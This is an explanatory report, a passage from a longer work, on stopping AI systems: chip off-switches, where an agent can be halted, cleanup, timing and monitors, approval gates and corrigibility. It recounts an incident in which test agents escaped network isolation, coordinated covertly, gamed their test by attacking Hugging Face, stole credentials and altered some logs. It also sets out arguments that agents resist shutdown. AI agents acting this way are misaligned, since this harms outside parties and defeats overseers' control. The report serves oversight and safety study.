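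None of these is an off-switch that would withstand a determined owner. Ansari rates both embedded off-switches and remote disablement as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to make the hardware secure enough. According to Ansari, they allowed another 4 years for the new chips to become widespread.

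Ansari also doubts that each of Petrie's blocks can stay within its budget of about 40,000 transistors once designers add protection against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage to make a check fail. Petrie's main design stores no secrets on the chip, so only the concern about voltage applies to it. Petrie argues that an attacker would have to disrupt thousands of separate circuits, and that the blocks could run their checks at random times, but nobody has tested this on a real chip.

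Ansari argues that the protection does not have to be perfect. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the switch on one chip, but repeating the work on thousands would cost too much. A weakness that somebody inserts during design or manufacture is more dangerous, because every chip would have it.

### The dispute over chip licences

In August 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that run most AI models.) China's internet regulator had accused Nvidia of hiding a remote kill switch in the H20, a chip made for Chinese data centres, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason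 to be emphatic, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

Nvidia says that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, and this is true of the licensing service, even though Petrie's blocks are highly redundant. If the service failed for long enough, every chip that depended on it would stop, as the freight company's machines did in the example. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore contact or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. If somebody destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would be permanently unusable, so he also wants backups in several places. These precautions are reasonable, but waiting days for a licence to expire is far too slow a way to stop an AI system in the middle of an attack.

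Nvidia also calls built-in kill switches a gift to hackers. That objection applies more to a switch that obeys an "off" command than to a licence, because a thief who stole the signing key could keep chips running but could not order them to stop. To stop them, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or block renewals. Petrie would guard against theft by requiring several parties to sign each licence and by using different keys for different batches of chips. Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but also makes it more likely that a missing signatory will delay a legitimate renewal.

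The hardest objection to answer is that whoever controls renewal could abuse that power. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. CNAS replies that operating licences need no secret monitoring or insecure back doors. That answers the objection about secrecy, but the buyer would still depend on somebody else's permission. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because the ability to disable chips would give one party leverage over every country that imports them. Some proposals would require approval from a majority of a group of governments, but according to Ansari nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. A later section covers a government's power to order a stop.

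Nvidia has since expanded its chip tracking but has not added kill switches. Its location-checking software began as an optional update, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, under pressure from Congress over smuggling to China, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* explains that the tool verifies which chips a provider has and where they are. The tool can't stop the chips, because it only reads data from the servers and sends it to Nvidia, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes.

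The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in November 2026, would require a way to locate exported chips but not a way to disable them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the location requirement, calling it untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

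Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. If Ansari's assessment is right, Congress could pass such a law years before chip makers can build a licence check that a determined owner cannot defeat.

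## What keeps running after the machine stops?

Suppose the freight company's VM is off, because the forced stop worked or the lease ran out on time. The agent can make no new decisions, but it has spent the day sending instructions to banks, hauliers and other computers, and many of those instructions will still take effect.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez wants the law to require a way to stop an agent at every site where somebody could halt it. An agent like the freight company's has six such sites.

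| Site | How to halt the agent there | What this achieves | What it misses | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Tell it to stop, or retrain it to refuse the task | The agent can finish tidily, if the model complies | Commands already running, and models that ignore the order | The developer trains it and the owner instructs it |
| Its interfaces to tools | Revoke credentials or block connections | Email, booking and payment systems accept no new orders | Orders they have already accepted, and work inside the VM | The owner, and the firms that run the tools |
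| The agent program's server | Force the VM to stop | The program and every command in the VM end | Jobs and copies on other machines | The owner, through the control plane, and the operator |
| The model's servers | Refuse one customer's requests, or take the model offline | The agent gets no new decisions from that model | Commands under way, and programs that switch to another model | The developer |
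| The processors | Disable the chips, or withhold their licence | All computing on those chips ends | Other chips, and orders already sent | Nobody yet; in most proposals, a manufacturer or regulator |
| The power supply | Cut the power | Everything on the host, or in the building, ends | Machines elsewhere, and orders already sent | The operator, or whoever runs the building |

Perez points out that the model only requests actions and the agent program carries them out, so a model's resistance to shutdown has no effect until a program acts on it. Halting the agent at its tools or its server therefore doesn't require the model's cooperation.

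A shutdown at any of the last three sites in the table also affects other people whose work depends on that site. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 concerned only foreign nationals, but Perez explains that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. A developer can refuse a single customer more easily, since it knows which account each request comes from.

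Nobody in the freight company's arrangement sees everything the agent is doing. The developer receives the prompts but not the bank's records, and the cloud provider may see only that the machine is busy. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between model providers, the firms that build systems on their models and the firms that deploy those systems. In an emergency, whoever presses the switch may not know what else to stop.

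### After the stop at the freight company

Suppose an agent sends the bank forty payments to hauliers, to be processed at 6 p.m., and the VM is stopped at 2:05 p.m. The bank doesn't know about the stop, so it will still make the payments unless an employee finds the list and withdraws them before six. After that, the company has to ask the hauliers for its money back.

The agent also emailed 200 customers about new delivery times. Nobody can recall those emails, so the company can only send corrections.

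Changed records are harder to notice. The agent altered the delivery addresses on thirty shipments, and the warehouse will print labels from them tomorrow morning. If the booking system doesn't record who made each change, those thirty shipments look like all the others. Restoring last night's backup would correct the addresses, but it would also erase everything staff entered today.

The agent also writes small programs to repair the booking software. It installed one on the booking system's server, where it runs at midnight and merges duplicate customer records. This program doesn't use an AI model, and stopping the VM doesn't affect it. If the program has its own password, revoking the agent's credentials doesn't affect it either.

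The agent had also asked a customs broker's agent to file some declarations. That agent runs on the broker's machines under the broker's account, so the freight company can only ask the broker to stop it. An agent that is still running may also act on messages that a halted agent left in a shared channel, like the one OpenAI's agents set up before the Hugging Face attack.

Stopping the agent can also cause new VMs to start. Some scaling software adds machines when work piles up, and customers' emails pile up as soon as the agent stops answering them. The company has to turn off this scaling rule as well as the one that replaces failed machines.

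The model keeps running for other customers. It may also finish its reply to the agent's last prompt, which is harmless because no program is left to receive it. But if the model's developer runs tools such as web search or code execution on its own servers, a request already under way there could still have effects after the VM is off.

According to Perez, many deployed agents have no way to roll back their actions. For the freight company, a holding queue would probably be more useful than a faster switch. If the agent's payments and emails had to wait half an hour on a machine that the agent couldn't reach, an employee could freeze the queue and discard whatever was in it. The delay would also slow replies to customers.

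### The British advice on "pulling the plug"

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-security agency, published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. In an emergency, the NCSC says, an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and "halt autonomous AI agent activity immediately" (quoted in Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). Stopping the AI process may not be enough, so the NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut it off from the model.

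The NCSC is asking for a halt at several of the table's sites at once, so that if one fails, another can make up for it. How the company cuts the link to the model matters, because a firewall around the original VM would not stop a copy of the agent program on another machine. If the company instead asked the developer to block its account, the block would stop new decisions for every copy using that account.

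Other parts of the advice would help with the cleanup. The NCSC recommends that each agent have its own identity, distinct from any human user's. The freight company could then search the booking system for everything done under that identity. This search would not work if the agent had been logging in as a member of staff. Turner adds that the NCSC wants logs of network traffic, access and the agent's own activity, protected against later alteration. The company could use these logs to work out which outside firms to telephone. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC also suggests keeping the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model separate where possible, which should make it easier to halt one without stopping the others.

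Outsiders also need to know whom to contact. The NCSC advises organisations to make it easy for others to tell where an agent's activity comes from, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. One method Turner mentions is to include identifying information in the agent's outgoing messages. This could have helped Hugging Face in July, when it stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only four days later, according to Perez.

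Stopping a test doesn't remove anything the models have left on somebody else's platform, even when no model has escaped. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notified the code-sharing platform GitHub after models accessed it during one of the institute's evaluations. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so this was not an escape.

The surest way to limit what keeps running after the machines stop is to restrict their network access beforehand. Turner describes four levels of restriction, from unrestricted access to a locally hosted model with no outside connection. At the strictest level, stopping the machines would stop nearly everything. That level would suit an agent that analyses old shipping records, but not one that has to email customers and book lorries.

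### Why the order matters

Stopping immediately is good for the agent itself but can be bad for everything around it. Perez contrasts an escalator, which almost anyone can stop safely, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop may cause the release it was meant to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut the plant down in a set sequence. Halting one train affects others, so a railway also has to coordinate the stop across its network. An AI agent resembles both the plant and the railway, and is harder to stop safely because the parts belong to different firms.

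For example, the freight company's agent might be moving a consignment of vaccines from a lorry that has broken down. It cancels the first booking, then makes a second. If the VM stops between the two, the vaccines have no lorry, and no record shows that they need one. Databases avoid this with transactions, which apply a group of changes either completely or not at all. But a transaction inside the freight company's database can't include a booking at another firm.

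Services that depend on the agent may also make errors when it stops replying. Suppose the warehouse's planning software requests the next day's collections from the agent every evening. If the software treats a missing reply as "no collections", it will tell the drivers to stay at home.

The emergency steps given earlier for a leaking agent therefore need two additions when other firms rely on its work. First, the company should suspend the agent's accounts rather than delete them. If the bank lets only the account that ordered a payment cancel it, deleting that account would make the forty payments hard to cancel. Second, somebody should warn the people who depend on the agent, starting with those who will act soonest. In the example, that means warning the bank before six and the warehouse before its evening plan.

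Cutting off the model while leaving the VM on is often a bad idea, because the agent can no longer check the results of commands still running or notice a mistake. The company should cut the link and stop the VM together. If it has a reason to keep the machine on for investigators, it should pause the VM instead of stopping it.

Whether the company should let the agent wind down in an orderly way depends on what the agent is doing. If it is leaking fifty addresses a minute, a ten-minute wind-down exposes 500 customers, which is worse than leaving a consignment stranded. But if it is quoting prices that are slightly too low, ten more minutes costs very little, and the company can let it finish the vaccine booking first. In a statement about the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for "clear plans for responding when the unexpected happens". A useful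 plan would specify in advance which kinds of fault require an immediate stop, because an employee watching a leak has no time to work it out.

### What a safe state would require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button, or something similar, that brings them to a halt in a safe state. Perez complains that rules of this kind rarely specify what counts as one. For a lathe the answer is fairly obvious, since nothing moves and nobody gets hurt. For an agent it takes longer to spell out. The freight company would be in a safe state when all of the following were true:

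- No copy of the agent is running, and none can start without an employee's approval.
- Every outside service refuses the agent's credentials, including any that it created for itself.
- Somebody has cancelled, or knowingly accepted, each payment, booking, scheduled job and delegated task that was still pending.
- The company knows which records the agent changed, and has corrected them or marked them as doubtful.
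- People or other software have taken over the work that customers and partners are waiting for.

The company can force the VM to stop within minutes, but the third and fourth conditions might take days. No button can meet them, so a law that asks for a button and a safe state is really asking for a button and a good deal of clerical work. (A later section covers what the law requires.)

Restarting can undo the safe state. Suppose the agent sent a payment and the VM stopped before the program logged it. A new copy that resumes from the log would send the payment again. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number so that the bank can reject duplicates. None of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Anthropic's restoration of its withdrawn models in June is a better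 guide. The company restored access in stages and relaunched Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method of evading safeguards that had prompted the government's order.

### Copies on other machines

In the cases above, the company can find out what is still running and whom to ask about it, but that may not be true of copies. A copy of the agent program alone is manageable because it needs a model, and the model's developer can refuse its requests. A copy of the model's weights needs only suitable hardware, and whoever has that hardware controls the copy.

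Suppose the freight company had built its agent on an openly released model and then discovered a dangerous fault in that model. The company can stop its own VMs. The model's developer can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but it can't disable or replace the copies that other people have already downloaded, and those people may not want the correction. The developer can't disable or replace stolen copies either, and it may not know who has them.

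In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list measures that governments could use to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide. They want governments to build this capacity before they need it. They rate each measure's technical readiness as "high" if no technological hurdle remains, "medium" if it would take significant effort, and "low" if no working prototype exists and important aspects are still undefined. The measures below apply most directly to copies.

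| Measure | Readiness | What it could do about copies |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres | High | Show where large models could be running |
| Controls at the level of the data centre | High | Halt a copy in a known data centre |
| Limiting the open release of dangerous models | High | Prevent copies, but not recall them |
| Protecting weights against theft | Medium | Prevent copies, but not recall them |
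| Chips that verify their own location | Low | Find machines outside known data centres |
| Controls built into the chips | Low | Halt a copy wherever the chip is |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low | Reach models small enough to run at home |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low | Make a leaked copy hard to use |

Most measures that are ready work before the weights spread, or in data centres that the authorities already know about. Few existing measures would work on a copy on an unknown machine. Barnett and colleagues say that once powerful weights are available to malicious actors or the public, it becomes very hard to prevent their use. They hope that rules on computing power could exempt home computers, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread.

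The grades are the researchers' own preliminary estimates and concern only technology. Limiting open releases rates "high" because a government could forbid them, but the grade does not reflect whether it would want to or whether other countries would follow. The "high" for data-centre controls is fair for limits on the connections between machines. The same entry also includes kill switches for chips, for which "high" looks generous because Ansari found no working prototype.

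Tying models to particular hardware would be the most useful of the missing measures against theft, because it would work without anyone having to find the thief. But the developer would have to build in the restriction before the theft, and it would not affect models already in circulation.

Until such measures exist, the targets of a copy that nobody can locate have to stop it themselves. Hugging Face did this in July by defending its own systems, but a firm with a weaker security team might have failed.

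## Can the switch act before the AI system does?

Hugging Face had to defend itself in July because nobody at OpenAI had stopped the agents in time. To prevent harm with a kill switch, somebody or something has to detect the problem, decide to stop the system, and then stop it, all before the damage becomes permanent:

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to irreversible harm.

A forced stop or any of the other methods described earlier affects only the stopping time, which is usually the shortest of the three.

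### How much an agent can do before it stops

Suppose the freight company's agent begins to misbehave, taking one action every 5 seconds. In this invented example, a monitor detects the problem after 2 minutes, an employee takes 30 minutes to decide what to do, and the forced stop takes 10 seconds. The agent takes about 386 actions in those 1,930 seconds (120 + 1,800 + 10). Shortening the forced stop to 1 second would prevent only about two of them, while shortening the employee's decision to 5 minutes would prevent 300.

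Most of those actions may be harmless, so how long the harm takes also matters. Suppose the agent is copying one terabyte of company records, or 8 trillion bits, to a stranger's server. At 10 gigabits a second, the copy takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, and finishes before the employee has decided what to do. At 100 megabits a second, it takes about 22 hours, so the same 32-minute response would stop the agent after it had copied about 24 gigabytes, or 2.4 per cent of the records.

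The company can therefore gain far more time by capping the connection in advance than by buying a faster switch. The same is true of other limits. An agent that can send only 20 emails an hour will send about 11 during the company's response, however fast it works. Limits also slow down legitimate work, so a sensible setting is slightly above what the agent needs in its busiest normal hour.

Even with such a cap, an AI system can send out smaller files quickly. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents downloaded a private file of 731 megabytes, which would take just under a minute to transfer at 100 megabits a second.

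### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The first signs of trouble came in May 2026, two months before the attack, when agents that OpenAI was training began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI had meant many of them to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access late that month.

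On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the software service crashed it, and the next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. However, the leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' messages were, and OpenAI resumed its cyber-security tests on 7 July.

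The main events after that were as follows.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds working credentials of Hugging Face users, which were already public |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's systems |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, early | Many of the agents' runs end |
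| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
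| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model chiefly responsible |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family of models |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine security alerts. The disclosure gives no time for the first detection, but it was published on a Thursday and dates the detection to "earlier this week". The agents broke in on Saturday, so they probably had more than a day before anyone noticed. According to OpenAI, they took under 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

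The agents worked quickly, though more slowly than the imaginary agent in the freight company example. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 reconstructed actions for 11 July, the busiest day, an average of one every 11 seconds.

OpenAI also commissioned an outside investigation from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents had impossible test tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

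Wijk and colleagues also found that a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, a day before the company cut off access. They don't know why the runs ended, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI stopped the agents in time. The investigators took no payment for their work, but OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report.

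OpenAI didn't learn that its own agents were responsible for the attack until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and asked for help revoking them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

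The alarm that finally led OpenAI to its agents concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The first stops came 5 hours and 34 minutes after that alarm. During that time, at 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an internal store. By 16:48 they had also taken control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. A forced stop that took ten seconds could have prevented any of this only if somebody had ordered it sooner.

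The alarm of 27 June is more troubling because the responders correctly identified the source of the activity and then let it continue. Stopping that test might not have prevented the July attack, which came from later runs, but it could have led somebody to investigate the message board sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI says that some of them should have prompted an earlier response.

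### OpenAI's rule for responding to alarms

OpenAI's monitors check a model's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) for signs of dangerous behaviour. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and the most serious alarms page responders at any hour. Under the rule OpenAI introduced after the incident, the responders then have 30 minutes to clear the alarm or pause the activity.

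On 27 June the staff needed a reason to stop the test. The new rule would rightly have required them to justify letting it run instead. Knowing which test it was would not have been enough, because the alarm was genuine.

The rule could still allow up to an hour between the monitor's warning and the pause, enough time for 720 actions by an agent that acts every 5 seconds. If OpenAI had met a one-hour deadline on 19 July, it would have paused the agents by 13:03, well before they read the 956 secrets. An hour would have been too slow on 11 July, when agents obtained Hugging Face's confidential data at 04:38 and had shared production credentials with one another by 05:04, 26 minutes later. With an hour's delay, the alarm would have had to come before the break-in to prevent them from sharing the credentials.

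OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on these evaluations in July. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since agents were discussing their plans openly for days beforehand. But Wijk and colleagues were not asked to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so nobody independent has confirmed it. It is also easier to detect an incident after studying it, and paging the security team does not guarantee that the agents will be stopped, as the events of 27 June show.

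Monitoring can also fail because the records are incomplete or altered. OpenAI says it observed no tampering that affected the logs its monitors read, but Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it was also building a system that pages people and ends the evaluation if they don't respond within a short time, and tools to find and halt every evaluation of a given type at once. OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown, which would remove the 30-minute decision, by far the longest delay in the freight company's example, but would not correct the monitor's mistakes.

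### Predicting a violation before it happens

A monitor could also gain time by recognising trouble before any harm occurs. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates how likely an agent is to break a safety rule in its next few steps. It is meant for cases where each step looks innocent, such as when an agent reads customers' emails, saves notes and then sends a summary that includes their personal details.

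The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It uses these to assign the agent one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The agent can't return from "violated", because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Dhodapkar and Pishori used records of past runs to estimate the chance of moving from each level to every other in a single step. Their model is a Markov chain, which means the next level depends only on the current one. Raising the table of one-step chances, *P*, to the power *h* gives the table for *h* steps, *Pʰ*. The monitor looks up the chance of reaching "violated" within a set number of steps and intervenes if that chance exceeds a chosen threshold. It uses a separate table for each type of task. An agent at the "mild" level has an 85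 per cent chance of a violation within five steps during research and communication work, but under 5 per cent when debugging code or administering a computer system.

The researchers collected 357 runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. They built the tables from 285 runs and tested the monitor on the other 72. The monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7 per cent) and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 harmless runs (11.8 per cent). Its warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that judged each step separately caught only 52.6 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2 per cent of harmless runs.

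For an agent that acts every 5 seconds, 3.7 steps is about 18 seconds. That is enough time for an automatic pause but not for a person to read the alarm.

The results are less impressive than they look, because the type of task predicts most of the violations. All 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. A company that flagged every task of the first two types, without watching the agent, would catch 180 of the 186 violations in the full set of runs (97 per cent) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 harmless runs (12 per cent), which is about as good as the monitor. The experiment is therefore better evidence that risk varies by task than that a monitor can predict violations.

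Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the monitor can't read what an email contains, so it may count a properly anonymised summary as a leak. This probably inflates the number of violations in communication tasks. They report that a check takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond, but that figure can't cover the 15 per cent of steps in which a language model has to classify the action first. They calculate that every agent would eventually commit a violation if it ran unsupervised forever. This follows from a model in which risk can rise but never fall, but real agents finish their tasks and stop.

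### False alarms and automatic stops

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real trouble is rare. Suppose the freight company's agent carries out 10,000 tasks a month, of which 10 would cause serious harm, and the company installs a monitor with the error rates from the *SafetyDrift* test. The monitor would catch nine or ten of the harmful tasks. It would also raise false alarms on 11.8 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 1,179 tasks. The chance that any one alarm is real would be

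(10 × 0.947) ÷ (10 × 0.947 + 9,990 × 0.118) ≈ 0.008,

or about 1 in 125. In the researchers' own test, 36 of the 40 alarms were real, but only because more than half of the runs ended in a violation.

If an employee spent five minutes on each alarm, the company would need about 99 hours of work a month to find nine or ten real problems. The employee would probably start dismissing alarms without reading them long before the end of the month. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 11.8 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The 34 harmless runs in the test are far too few to show whether a monitor has reached that rate.

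With these figures, the monitor stops about 125 harmless tasks for each harmful one. Automatic stopping is still worthwhile if the harm it prevents would cost more than about 125 mistaken stops. If each mistaken stop delays a booking at a cost of $10, the threshold is about $1,250. Leaking the customer database would cost far more, so the company should let the monitor stop the agent on signs of a leak. Quoting one customer the wrong price would cost less, so the company should send pricing errors to an employee to review.

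The less harm a mistaken stop does, the more readily a company can automate it. This is a good reason for the monitor to pause the VM and let the employee decide whether to resume it or force a stop. The employee can then take 30 minutes to decide without the agent taking another 360 actions. But a pause can still do harm, as the stranded vaccines in the previous section showed.

OpenAI's plan for autonomous shutdown is easier to justify for evaluations than for its public services. Stopping a test by mistake wastes computing time and delays research. If the same monitor took a model offline for every customer, thousands of businesses would lose their agents mid-task. For public services, an automatic stop should affect only the account or task that triggered the alarm, unless there is evidence of a wider problem.

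### Actions that need approval beforehand

Some harm is complete and irreversible as soon as the agent acts. This leaves practically no time to intervene, so no switch can meet the timing condition, and somebody has to check the action before it happens.

The freight company can decide which actions need approval by asking whether each one could do serious and permanent harm within the company's 32-minute response time. The answers might look like this.

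| Action | Time until nobody can undo it | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a payment for 6 p.m. | Hours | Monitoring, and an employee who can cancel it |
| Making an instant payment | Seconds | Approval above a set amount |
| Telling one customer about a late delivery | Seconds, but a mistake does little harm | An hourly limit |
| Sending customer data or passwords outside the company | Seconds | Approval |
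| Changing a record that has a backup | Days, until newer backups replace it | A log of changes |
| Deleting the backups | Seconds | Approval |
| Moving a crane near people | Immediate | Approval, and the crane's own safety controls |
| Changing the agent's own limits, credentials or monitoring | Varies, but later stops may fail | Approval by somebody who doesn't depend on the agent's work, or a complete ban |

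The last of these may do no damage by itself, but it is on the list because an agent that weakens its own monitoring slows the company's response to everything it does afterwards.

Requiring a person to approve every action would fail for the same reason as requiring a person to renew very short leases. A second model can reduce the burden by checking the riskier actions first. In OpenAI's Codex, a feature called "auto-review" has a second model examine actions that require elevated permissions before they run, and either block the risky ones or ask the user to confirm. OpenAI tried this on a sample of runs from the July incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in promoting its own product, but they suggest that such a check can remove much of the danger. Deleting the only backup should still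 need a person's approval, because the check can miss dangerous actions.

The person also needs enough information to judge the request. In the *SafetyDrift* example, sending a summary of customer feedback is routine, and an employee who sees only the words "send summary to team" will approve it. The request should show the full message and its recipients, and list any sensitive files the agent has read. If nobody replies, the action should not go ahead.

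Approval must also come through a channel that agents can't write to. During the July attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. If the freight company's agent reads approvals from a shared mailbox or chat channel, another agent could approve its actions in the same way. The program that carries out the actions should therefore check for a signed approval, and the company should keep the employee's signing key where no agent can use it.

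## Can an AI system be designed to accept being switched off?

Limits, monitors and approvals hold back an agent that might try to get round them. Researchers have also looked for ways to build an agent that has no reason to try. They call such an agent corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone. Most of this work is mathematical and concerns idealised agents that score every possible outcome and choose the action with the best expected score. A language model has no such scoring rule written into it, so the proofs apply to real systems only as far as those systems behave like the idealised ones.

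### Why a chess robot would protect itself

Omohundro (2008) made the basic argument with a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of that paper, he points out that the robot plays no more chess once somebody turns it off. If it judges actions by the chess they lead to, it will give a very low score to any action that lets somebody turn it off, and will try to prevent that from happening.

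The robot can have a reason to disable its off switch without fearing death. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games, but there is a one in ten chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any of them. It can expect 900 wins if it leaves the switch alone, and 999 if it spends the time of one game disabling the switch. The same reasoning applies to almost any other task, because a machine can't fetch coffee or book freight while it is off.

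Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a designer may be able to counteract them. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals, and that staying on can serve one while harming another. If the chess robot also counted its owner's displeasure as equal to 100 lost games, disabling the switch would be worth 899 and the robot would leave it alone. Nobody can conclude that an agent will resist being switched off without knowing its goals and how much weight each has.

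Thorstad is right about the logic, but the reply is little help to designers. If the robot expected 2,000 more wins instead of 1,000, disabling the switch would be worth 1,899 and leaving it alone 1,800, so the same displeasure would no longer be enough to deter it. The designer has to give that displeasure a weight that works in every situation the agent will meet.

### The requirements for a corrigible agent

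*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term and set four requirements for a corrigible agent. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves their ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems. An agent that merely doesn't resist correction meets only part of this definition.

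They then studied a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five conditions for its scoring rule:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause somebody else to.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it does its ordinary work as well as it can.

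Soares and colleagues reject the obvious approach of penalizing an agent for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, because the agent would still gain by influencing its programmers and so would look for methods that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down makes it hard to meet the second and third conditions at once. Suppose the freight company's agent expects 100 points from a day's work. A shutdown reward of 10 points would give it a reason to protect itself from the button, while a reward of 500 would give it a reason to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a reward of 100 avoids both problems, and the right figure changes whenever the day goes better or worse than expected.

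### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors of *Corrigibility*, devised a method that adjusts the reward automatically. Let *N* be the agent's score for ordinary work and *S* its score for shutting down properly. The agent's total score is

*N*, if nobody presses the button;
*S* + *f*, if somebody does.

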